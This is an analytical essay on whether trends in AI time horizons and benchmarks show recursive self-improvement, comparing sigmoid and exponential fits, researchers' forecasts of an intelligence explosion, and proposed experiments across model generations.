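If E is the exponential's value, the logistic's value is 1,000 × E / (E + 999). The logistic is lower than the exponential by a fraction (E − 1) / (E + 999), and it has reached a fraction E / (E + 999) of its ceiling. These fractions are nearly equal, so the gap between the curves is about the share of the ceiling already reached. With measurements accurate to 20%, nobody could detect the ceiling until capability had reached about a fifth of it. If measurements could be wrong by a factor of two, nobody could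 detect it until about the inflection point, at half the ceiling.

Estimating the ceiling from early data is even harder. Suppose we know the starting value and the initial growth rate exactly and measure capability once, at generation 5. A reading of 30 implies a ceiling of 465, 31 implies 961, 31.5 implies 1,953, and 32 implies no ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this sensitivity and the lack of any sign that growth was slowing as reasons not to fit a logistic curve to its data.

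The same arithmetic limits what a clean exponential trend can prove. If measurements are accurate to within a factor of two, the trend rules out only ceilings below about twice the present level, which is one doubling away.

### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

METR's time horizons suit curve fitting because they have no built-in maximum. METR calculates each model's horizon from a curve of the model's success rate against task length. It found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

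In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* challenged that conclusion. It fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

This comparison favours the S-curve, as the paper acknowledges. The S-curve was fitted to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in its logarithm. On the paper's scale, missing a two-hour horizon by 10% produces nine times the squared error of missing a four-minute horizon by 100%, so the last few models largely determined the S-curve. The S-curve also had an extra parameter, and there were too few models to test either curve on data it had not been fitted to.

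The fit does predict a ceiling, though, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's estimates of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, which were released just before and just after the inflection date. The implied ceiling is therefore between three and four hours.

METR had published an estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 before the paper came out. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end was above the implied ceiling. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks, but that is unlikely to explain why the new estimate exceeded the ceiling, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks, the results generally stayed within the old intervals.

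By November, the gap was much wider. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's latest update found models such as GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take people about a working week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is at least ten times the ceiling implied by the S-curve.

The old exponential was also too low. If GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about ten hours by November 2026. Cotra (2026) describes a similar underestimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

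The paper proposed a second model, in which overall capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. It put the inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. The projection stayed close to the seven-month exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off, so a week-long horizon is far above this curve too.

These misses do not refute the paper's broader argument that progress will plateau unless new breakthroughs arrive. The paper presented its curves as plausible alternatives, not as rigorous forecasts, and called continued exponential growth plausible. The broader argument is hard to test because anyone can attribute continued growth to another breakthrough. It would make a prediction only if it specified in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how often to expect one.

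### When the tests become too easy

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, because the failures set an upper limit on the model's estimated time horizon. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set that limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

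When models saturate a benchmark, their scores usually level off because a score cannot exceed 100%. When they saturate the tasks used to estimate time horizons, the interval around the estimate becomes very wide. Neither result shows that the models have stopped improving.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues tries to solve this problem with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. Relying on estimates makes the human times less certain. Even in the original set, METR had no valid measured time for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

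Some of the new tasks test judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore describes work with checkable answers, as does the speed-up METR found at Anthropic. When every model scores zero on a test, models could be improving quickly without any change in the score, which is the opposite problem to saturation.

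If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but their doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, though this is untested. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and recent growth look slower.

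In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. This could also distort the trend in time horizons, because a model could go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

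Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should rise steadily with length for longer tasks. If AI found week-long and month-long tasks about equally difficult, steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, the same progress would look like the top of an S-curve.

Horizons look much shorter on real work, which may be the most important test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. His reconstruction of the benchmark trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for 1 September 2026. This is 133 times the central estimate for internal work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about nine minutes).

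Part of this gap may come from requests that no one could fulfil. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no system could reach 80% success. The benchmark figure is also an extrapolation from ECI scores, not a measured horizon. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, which a fixed share of impossible requests doesn't easily explain. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish a trend, but they are a good reason not to assume that real research ability doubles every 3.6 months.

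### Alexander's rule for trends of unknown cause

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander ranks the 2026 sigmoid fit first among failed predictions of a plateau, followed by the solar forecasts and then UN projections that kept expecting falling birth rates to stabilise. He also describes a real plateau in airspeed records, which rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when there was too little reason to pay for something faster.

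The failed forecasts are a fair warning against seeing an inflection point in the latest data. But Alexander chose them because they failed, so they can't show how often predictions of a plateau are wrong.

Lindy's Law, Alexander's name for expecting a trend of unknown cause to last about as long again, assumes that we are probably seeing the trend at an ordinary moment in its life, not right at the end. If it has run for a years and today is a random moment in its life, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

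s / (a + s)

Setting a to 7, for 2019 to 2026, gives Alexander's 22% chance (2/9) that the trend ends within two years. His seven more years are the median, though he calls them the average at one point. The formula also gives a 10% chance that the trend lasts more than another 63 years, and an infinite average remaining duration.

The answer depends heavily on which trend we choose. Counting from GPT-1 in 2018 lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years to 20%, while counting only the faster growth since 2024 raises it to about 50%. Someone who expects AI to keep improving and someone who expects the recent pace to fade can therefore both cite the rule.

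The rule that a trend will continue for as long as it already has also gives no warning of the trend's end, because it predicts the longest future just before then. If a trend lasts exactly 20 years, the rule predicts five more years after year five, when 15 remain, and 19 more after year 19, when only one remains. These errors balance over the trend's whole life.

Under the rule, the trend had about a 90% chance of surviving the nine months since the sigmoid paper, from February to November 2026, so the trend's survival is only weak evidence for the rule. Under Alexander's wording, any change in a trend's shape can count as its end, including an acceleration. The drop in the doubling time from seven months to about four was already such a change.

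The rule is most useful for checking claims that a plateau must be close merely because every exponential ends. The supply of money and electricity is a better guide to how long spending on chips can keep rising than the age of the trend is.

### The same progress on different scales

Even perfect data would not settle whether capability is growing exponentially, because the answer depends on the scale. A chess program that gains 200 Elo points a year against an unchanging opponent improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. The table shows both measures, along with the share of games it wins.

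| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo difference | −600 | −400 | −200 | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Odds of winning | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Share of games won (ignoring draws) | 3% | 9% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 91% | 97% |

Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a program's odds of winning by ten, but its share of games won follows an S-curve. The curve's inflection point comes in year three, when the program becomes as strong as its opponent, even though the program keeps improving at the same rate that year.

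Benchmarks scored as percentages work similarly. The date when scores begin to flatten depends on how hard the questions are. Developers can then write a harder benchmark, and the same models will be back at the bottom of a new S-curve.

The time horizon isn't capped at 100%, but its scale has other problems. *General capability* notes that METR's horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If equal numbers of minutes meant equal gains in capability, this one update would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is only about 1.3 doublings.

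The post suggests that the exponential growth in horizons may reflect how people work more than how AI improves. The time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder, in which case steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon. METR's data fit this account, since each rise of about six percentage points in the share of tasks solved goes with one doubling of the horizon. But the data don't show whether the share solved or the horizon is the right scale, and the post leaves that question open.

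A model's time horizon can become infinite without the model having the infinite capability that Ord's theorem describes. If a model solved every task in METR's set, its success rate would never fall to 50%, so the method would put no upper limit on its horizon. But this would only show that the model could do a particular set of software tasks, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. An ordinary computer program already has something like an infinite horizon for multiplication, since it can do calculations that would take a person weeks.

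### Why a bend does not identify its cause

Even if everyone agreed on the scale, an upward bend in the trend could come from recursive self-improvement, a new training method, faster growth in compute or a change in the test. A curve fitted to scores and release dates can't separate these causes, because it contains no information about who or what did the research.

The trends in both the ECI and METR's time horizons steepened in 2024, but the cause is hard to identify. The arrival of reasoning models could explain the change without any feedback, and *General capability* suggests that part of it may not have been real. METR had combined very short tasks with a separate set of longer ones, and the trend steepened at about the point where models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones.

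Longer tasks may exaggerate small improvements because they require many steps to go right. If a model completes each step correctly 90% of the time, it completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each step to 95% triples that to 36%. The ECI may also have exaggerated improvements, since many of the benchmarks added from 2024 onwards tested reasoning and separated models more sharply than older ones.

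This explanation is speculative, but it accounts for an odd result. Editing METR's data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The two measures may therefore share a distortion, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

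Even a real acceleration may not come from feedback. If progress became 60% faster, AI might have raised research effort, or reinforcement learning might have made the same effort more productive. The benchmark scores would be identical in both cases. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the second explanation accounts for some of the recent speed-up.

Yet a speed-up that AI did not cause can still be evidence about future feedback. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts the acceleration but doubts that AI contributed to it should conclude that research effort produces more progress than they had thought. If so, AI systems would also make more progress once they took over the research. This holds only if the higher returns last. They could fall again before AI does most of the research if reinforcement learning brought only one-time gains that were easy to get.

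A downward bend would be just as ambiguous. Feedback could be getting stronger while a shortage of chips slowed overall progress, or models could be improving at work that the benchmarks no longer measure. A straight line is also ambiguous, since growing help from AI could be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Anthropic's internal AECI scores include unreleased models and so show a bend sooner, but finding its cause would still require separate data on labour, compute and research methods.

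## Forecasts by researchers and forecasters

Curve fitting can't identify the cause of a speed-up, so forecasters have to make assumptions about how the feedback works. Some forecasters predict when a new capability will arrive, while others predict the pace of progress, the shape of the curve or the height of its ceiling.

### Forecasts of sustained acceleration

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who ran Forethought's 2025 simulations, estimated how much progress better software alone would bring once AI had taken over all AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

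The 60% figure is not the chance of self-sustaining acceleration, because full automation would bring a large initial speed-up that could deliver three years of progress within a year even if the pace was already falling. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives about a 50% chance that software progress would keep accelerating.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for an intelligence explosion. Its *Timelines Forecast* extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will become a superhuman coder, which must also work at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. In the scenario, automated coding then speeds up the rest of AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's most likely year for the explosion was 2027, but his median was already 2028.

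The team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, moved its forecasts earlier in November 2026 after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

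Their six methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. To get the earliest date, the team ran its existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. That speedup had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the model. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, the team kept the wrong runs.

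In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. He puts the chance at 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

Clark relies mainly on benchmarks. On a test of reproducing published research, for example, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, since researchers mostly make progress by scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Like Good, he doesn't specify how much better each successor would be, so his forecast doesn't determine the shape of the growth curve.

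Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. If better models keep making researchers more productive, each advance should bring the next one sooner. If the acceleration compounds in this way, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. She also estimates that researchers are now ten times as productive, but she calls that estimate very uncertain, and she had not seen the unredacted report.

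In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He argues that skill at solving well-defined problems matters even more in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want a method that works.

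### Forecasts of friction and limits

In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects three kinds of friction. First, automated research works best when there is a single score to improve, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Second, each extra agent adds less, because similar models have similar ideas and people have to direct the agents. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, but few can manage 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Third, people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

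Clark and Lambert draw opposite conclusions from PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents fine-tune small open models. By April 2026, models tuned by the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for those tuned by human experts. Clark calls this "already quite meaningful". Lambert thinks more than 90% of the challenge is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model has to keep its other abilities. If he is right, agents could close most of the gap in scores and still be far from replacing the experts.

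Lambert's point about human supervision has become harder to defend. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If AI can direct other AI, people will limit progress less, although similar models may still produce the same ideas.

Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The passage Lambert quotes includes a study in which patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. But patent counts don't measure how much each invention achieved or how much research it took. In the Jones-type model, a complexity brake means that β is above zero, which doesn't determine whether r is above 1. Allen also assumes that progress requires understanding intelligence,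 while Patel points out that recent progress in AI has needed little new theory.

Steve Newman makes a more general argument in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). Suppose a company spends $10 million a year making widgets, then spends $5 million on research that makes production 3% cheaper. The company saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. The company can reinvest the savings, but they are too small to fund accelerating growth.

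Newman expects progress in AI to follow a series of S-curves. He predicted that generative AI would level off well short of superhuman ability, and that rapid progress would resume only when developers added capabilities such as memory and iterative exploration. He could imagine progress doubling in pace for several years once AI matched elite human researchers, or continuing at its old pace for longer.

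In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether AI's intelligence could keep growing faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude greater than people's. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth, and that large gains in hardware have often brought much smaller gains in performance. He therefore thinks that claiming such growth is possible requires unusually strong evidence, and that the philosophical arguments of Chalmers and Nick Bostrom don't provide it.

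Thorstad's argument is strongest against predictions that extend today's acceleration over many orders of magnitude, because a year or so of faster progress is little evidence for them. It is much weaker against a forecast that progress will triple in pace and then level off.

### Positions in between

The June 2026 Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* takes no position on whether recursive self-improvement would level off or keep compounding. Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, but they don't rule out further acceleration. If recent trends hold until the end of the decade, effective compute will grow about 1,000-fold. They warn that when growth may be exponential or faster, small uncertainties grow so large that a median forecast may be of little use.

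They also point out that much could change even if the best models stopped improving. They conservatively expect the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall by a factor of four each year, so a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Companies could therefore run far more AI researchers of the same quality.

In response to METR's assessment, Davidson said he now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. He argues that if AI labour has already doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in compute, the strongest claims about bottlenecks must be wrong, but that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. He thinks it "could go either way", and that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

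METR (2025) reports forecasts, collected with the Forecasting Research Institute, from eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in general forecasting. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

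A doubling in pace at one company doesn't meet this definition. Progress across the frontier would have to average three times its 2018–2024 pace over 2027 and 2028. If it began 2027 at twice that pace and sped up steadily, it would have to reach four times that pace by the end of 2028. The definition also counts growth in chips, so heavy spending could meet it without any feedback, though both groups considered a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely. METR calls the results only suggestive because the groups were small and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

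### What the forecasts commit to

A single outcome can rarely refute a probability, so the last column gives the result that would count most against each forecast.

| Forecast | Shape | Size or date | Main premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Rapid burst, then limits | 60% chance of over three years' progress in one | High returns to research, with r around 1.2 | Full automation speeds up progress less than threefold |
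| AI 2027, April 2025 | Super-exponential | Most likely in 2027 | Automated coding greatly speeds up research | AI automates coding but research barely speeds up |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Continued acceleration | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | AI has already sped up progress 1.7-fold | No such researcher by 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Clark, May 2026 | Not specified | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | AI research is mostly engineering | Models still need people to build a successor in 2029 |
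| Cotra, November 2026 | Accelerating, if gains compound | Superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation | Gains to researchers keep growing | Progress stays at about twice its old pace |
| Patel, November 2026 | Years of progress in one | Superintelligence by 2030 | AI research suits AI's skill at well-defined problems | AI matches top researchers but progress barely speeds up |
| Lambert, March 2026 | Closer to linear than exponential | The next few years | Human judgement and coordination remain bottlenecks | Progress keeps accelerating as people do less |
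| Newman, 2023 | Series of S-curves | No date | Improvements get harder as AI gets better | Progress accelerates after research spending levels off |
| Thorstad, 2024 | No sustained explosion | No date | Diminishing returns and physical limits | Acceleration continues over several orders of magnitude |
| Genewein and colleagues, June 2026 | S-curve likely, but timing unknown | Possibly 1,000-fold more effective compute by 2030 | Friction usually slows growth in finite systems | Growth stays hyperbolic with no sign of friction |
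| Davidson, November 2026 | Could go either way | Two to three times faster after full automation | Labour helps, but compute may limit it later | Full automation barely changes the pace |
| METR pilot, 2025 | Threefold acceleration | 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) before 2029 | Participants' own judgements | One outcome can't test either median |

Lambert's forecast is the hardest to test because he doesn't say on which measure progress would look linear.

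### How earlier forecasts have fared

Cautious forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the best AI score on a hard programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though a reader pointed out that this meant solving only five of 15 problems, so the jump was less impressive than it sounds.

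The panel made a similar mistake the next spring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

*AI 2027* has overestimated some measures of progress and underestimated others. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research about as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The scenario's task lengths are more than 110 times as long as Naam's figures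 for real work at OpenAI and Google, although impossible requests may again explain part of the gap.

The group has also changed its forecasts repeatedly. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, partly because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's assessment later suggested that the early speed-up had been larger than the revised model allowed. These revisions show that the group responds to evidence, but they are also a good reason not to put much weight on any one date.

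Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold in 2026. If METR is right, even people who took the feedback seriously underestimated its early effect. But bold forecasts can also be decades too early, as was Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Newman's forecast is harder to grade. He expected little benefit from AI assistance in the near term, which fits the studies of early 2025. If progress at Anthropic did double, it did so before AI could do the most important research alone, which is sooner than he expected. Whether generative AI levelled off before reasoning models arrived is open to interpretation, because those models added something like the iterative exploration he had in mind.

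### Different definitions and different premises

Some of these forecasts conflict only because people use "explosion" to mean different things. Clark and Lambert could both be right if AI built its own successor in 2028 but each generation improved on the last by no more than before. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, from the development of a particular capability to human extinction. Forecasts of similar milestones can be fairly close. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

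It also matters which inputs may grow. Forethought distinguishes three explosions and gives each a rough chance of accelerating if people don't intervene:

- Better software alone: about 50%, with room for a trillionfold increase in effective compute.
- Better software and better chip designs: about 75%, with room for a further millionfold increase.
- Better software and chip designs, with robots also building the chip factories: about 90%, with room for another 100,000-fold increase using energy captured on Earth.

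Someone could therefore doubt a software explosion and still expect a slower one that includes chip production. A software explosion would be faster, but it would reach its limit after a trillionfold increase in effective compute, or about 40 doublings. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently doubled every three months, so 40 doublings would equal about ten years of progress at the recent rate.

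Some forecasts differ even when their definitions are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If a majority of the panel ever agrees that such AI exists, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050. Patel expects AI to match the best experts by 2030. His standard is no lower, apart from the cost limit, so definitions explain little of the 20-year gap. Timing may explain part of it, since the panel answered in April and May, before the evidence that changed Patel's mind.

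The METR pilot best indicates how much premises matter, because everyone answered the same question. When participants assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median forecast barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose from 8% to 18%. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from different expectations about what AI could do. Some misunderstanding remained despite a careful definition. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did.

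Forecasters who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about what happens after AI takes over the research. Davidson, like Lifland and colleagues, expects automation sooner because of METR's assessment, but is less confident than they are that progress would then keep accelerating. The difference depends mainly on whether automated researchers could keep finding improvements without much more compute, which none of the existing forecasts has tested.

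## What measurements across successive generations would decide the question

To find out whether automated researchers could keep making progress without much more compute, someone would have to measure several successive generations of AI. A single model gives only one gain over its predecessor, and the hypotheses differ on how that gain changes from one generation to the next. The measurements would also have to include what went into each model.

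### What each hypothesis predicts

Four quantities matter most, and a company could record all of them:

- The gain per generation is the improvement over the previous model with outside inputs, such as chips and staff, held fixed. On a logarithmic scale, such as doublings of algorithmic efficiency, equal gains mean exponential growth.
- Generation time runs from the day a model starts helping with research to the day its successor does.
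- Effort per gain is the research effort, human and automated, that one more doubling takes.
- Carry-over is the share of AI-made improvements that still help in the next system. It corresponds to χ in Burtsev's reproduction number.

| Hypothesis | Gain per generation | Generation time | Effort per gain | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | Shrinks from the start | Constant or longer | Rises faster than AI adds effort | Low or falling |
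| S-curve | Steady or rising, then shrinks towards zero | Any pattern, even shorter | Rises slowly, then steeply near the ceiling | Steady, unless testing sets the ceiling |
| Steady exponential | Constant | Constant | Rises exactly as fast as AI adds effort | Constant |
| Acceleration | Constant or rising | Shorter, if gains are constant | Rises more slowly than AI adds effort | High and steady, or rising |

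Looking at only one measurement can be misleading. Suppose each gain is 10% smaller than the last, but each generation takes 20% less time. The pace of progress then rises by 12.5% per generation, so progress appears to accelerate. But if this pattern continues, total progress has a limit, because the gains can never add up to more than ten times the first one.

Researchers also need to measure the gain on a scale without a maximum score. Burtsev suggests using the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, at constant prices. If that cost halves in every generation, the gains are equal. But this measure misses new abilities, because a task that no earlier model could do has no earlier cost to compare.

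### Varying labour and compute

An experiment could vary labour and compute separately. The two conflicting estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* are based on company records, which don't allow this. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

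Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well as compute. To save money, they suggest that a company could use AI agents in place of human researchers, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would cost almost nothing, but a doubling is probably too small to be informative. The table shows how much total research input rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

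| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 2 | Labour × 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.3 |

Managers could perhaps distinguish the first row from the others, but hardly anyone could reliably tell a gain of 1.3 from one of 1.5. An experiment with 16 times the labour would clearly separate those two cases. Such an experiment is impractical with people but fairly easy with agents, although agents built on the same model may duplicate one another's ideas more than people would.

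Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. Training small models with each combination of old or new data and old or new algorithms would help answer this. They admit that experiments may not settle the debate, partly because researchers could still interpret the results with a flawed model. Testing whether an algorithm works at frontier scale also requires paying for a frontier training run.

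A forum post, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, raises a more basic objection. For the next year or two, experiments will use AI systems that still need people for part of the research. Returns in these experiments may fade even if fully automated research would take off. This is a good reason not to treat a plateau in 2026 as a forecast, but repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the plateau was coming later. The post also recommends setting up such experiments now, so that they are cheap to run when the results matter more.

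### The same budget for successive models

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing research ability directly. It gave ten frontier models the same unfinished language model, 1,000 hours of chip time and $300 for their own running costs. Each had up to six days to turn the language model into a useful assistant. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76% of the gap between the starting model and NVIDIA's own finished version across 12 benchmarks.

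Models given equal budgets used very different amounts of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and used only 19 hours of chip time, yet people preferred the assistant it built to two others whose builders had each used about 1,000 hours. A comparison of generations would therefore need to record both each model's budget and how much of it the model used.

In a second stage, the same ten models spent up to three more days improving their assistants with the help of users' votes. The median share of the gap closed on the benchmarks rose by only two percentage points. Human ratings, adjusted for length and formatting, rose by a median of 28 points relative to NVIDIA's version, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. Improvement therefore seems to have almost stopped when measured by the benchmarks but continued when measured by the votes.

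The builders came from different companies and never used their assistants as researchers, so the experiment didn't test recursion. A better version would use successive models from one company and also vary the starting point. The example below uses invented numbers, and each cell gives the points gained on the same budget.

| Builder | Starting from the old best system | Starting from the new best system |
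|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 8 |
| New model | 13 | 10.4 |

Reading down a column shows that the new model is 30% better at research. Further progress has also become harder, and reading across a row shows that the same model now makes 20% less of it. The next gain is therefore only 4% larger than the last (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). Without the right-hand column, someone would see the 30% improvement in research ability and expect rapid acceleration.

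The comparison between 10 and 10.4 is close to a formal test in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). A system passes if it can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the system that produced it needed, or a larger improvement with the same resources. The process counts as recursive improvement only if this happens over several generations, and if changing part of the older system would have changed its successor. The last condition rules out a series of better models that people built without AI's help.

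### Frozen models as controls

A frozen control keeps one part of the loop unchanged while the rest improves. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes two kinds. In a fixed-improver control, the original system keeps making all the changes, as in one of the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. In a frozen-knowledge control, the improver stays the same but loses access to what it has learned. Removing that access is easy when the knowledge is in notes or code, and much harder when it is in the model's weights.

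*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) calls a gain self-improvement only if it can be compared with a control lineage. Most company claims about self-improvement would not yet meet that standard.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong even with good controls. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of a research agent while the underlying models and the budget for testing each version stay fixed. In eight days it made seven successive improvements, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

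Srikanth and colleagues then let one of the improved agents do the rewriting. It kept finding improvements. The most important comparison was whether it was better at this than the human-built agent, but they could not tell, even in a small loop with fixed models, because the results were noisy and more runs cost too much.

The gains also transferred unevenly to other work. The final agent beat the original on all four outside benchmarks, but a version from about halfway through the run beat the final one on two of them, so some of the later gains did not transfer.

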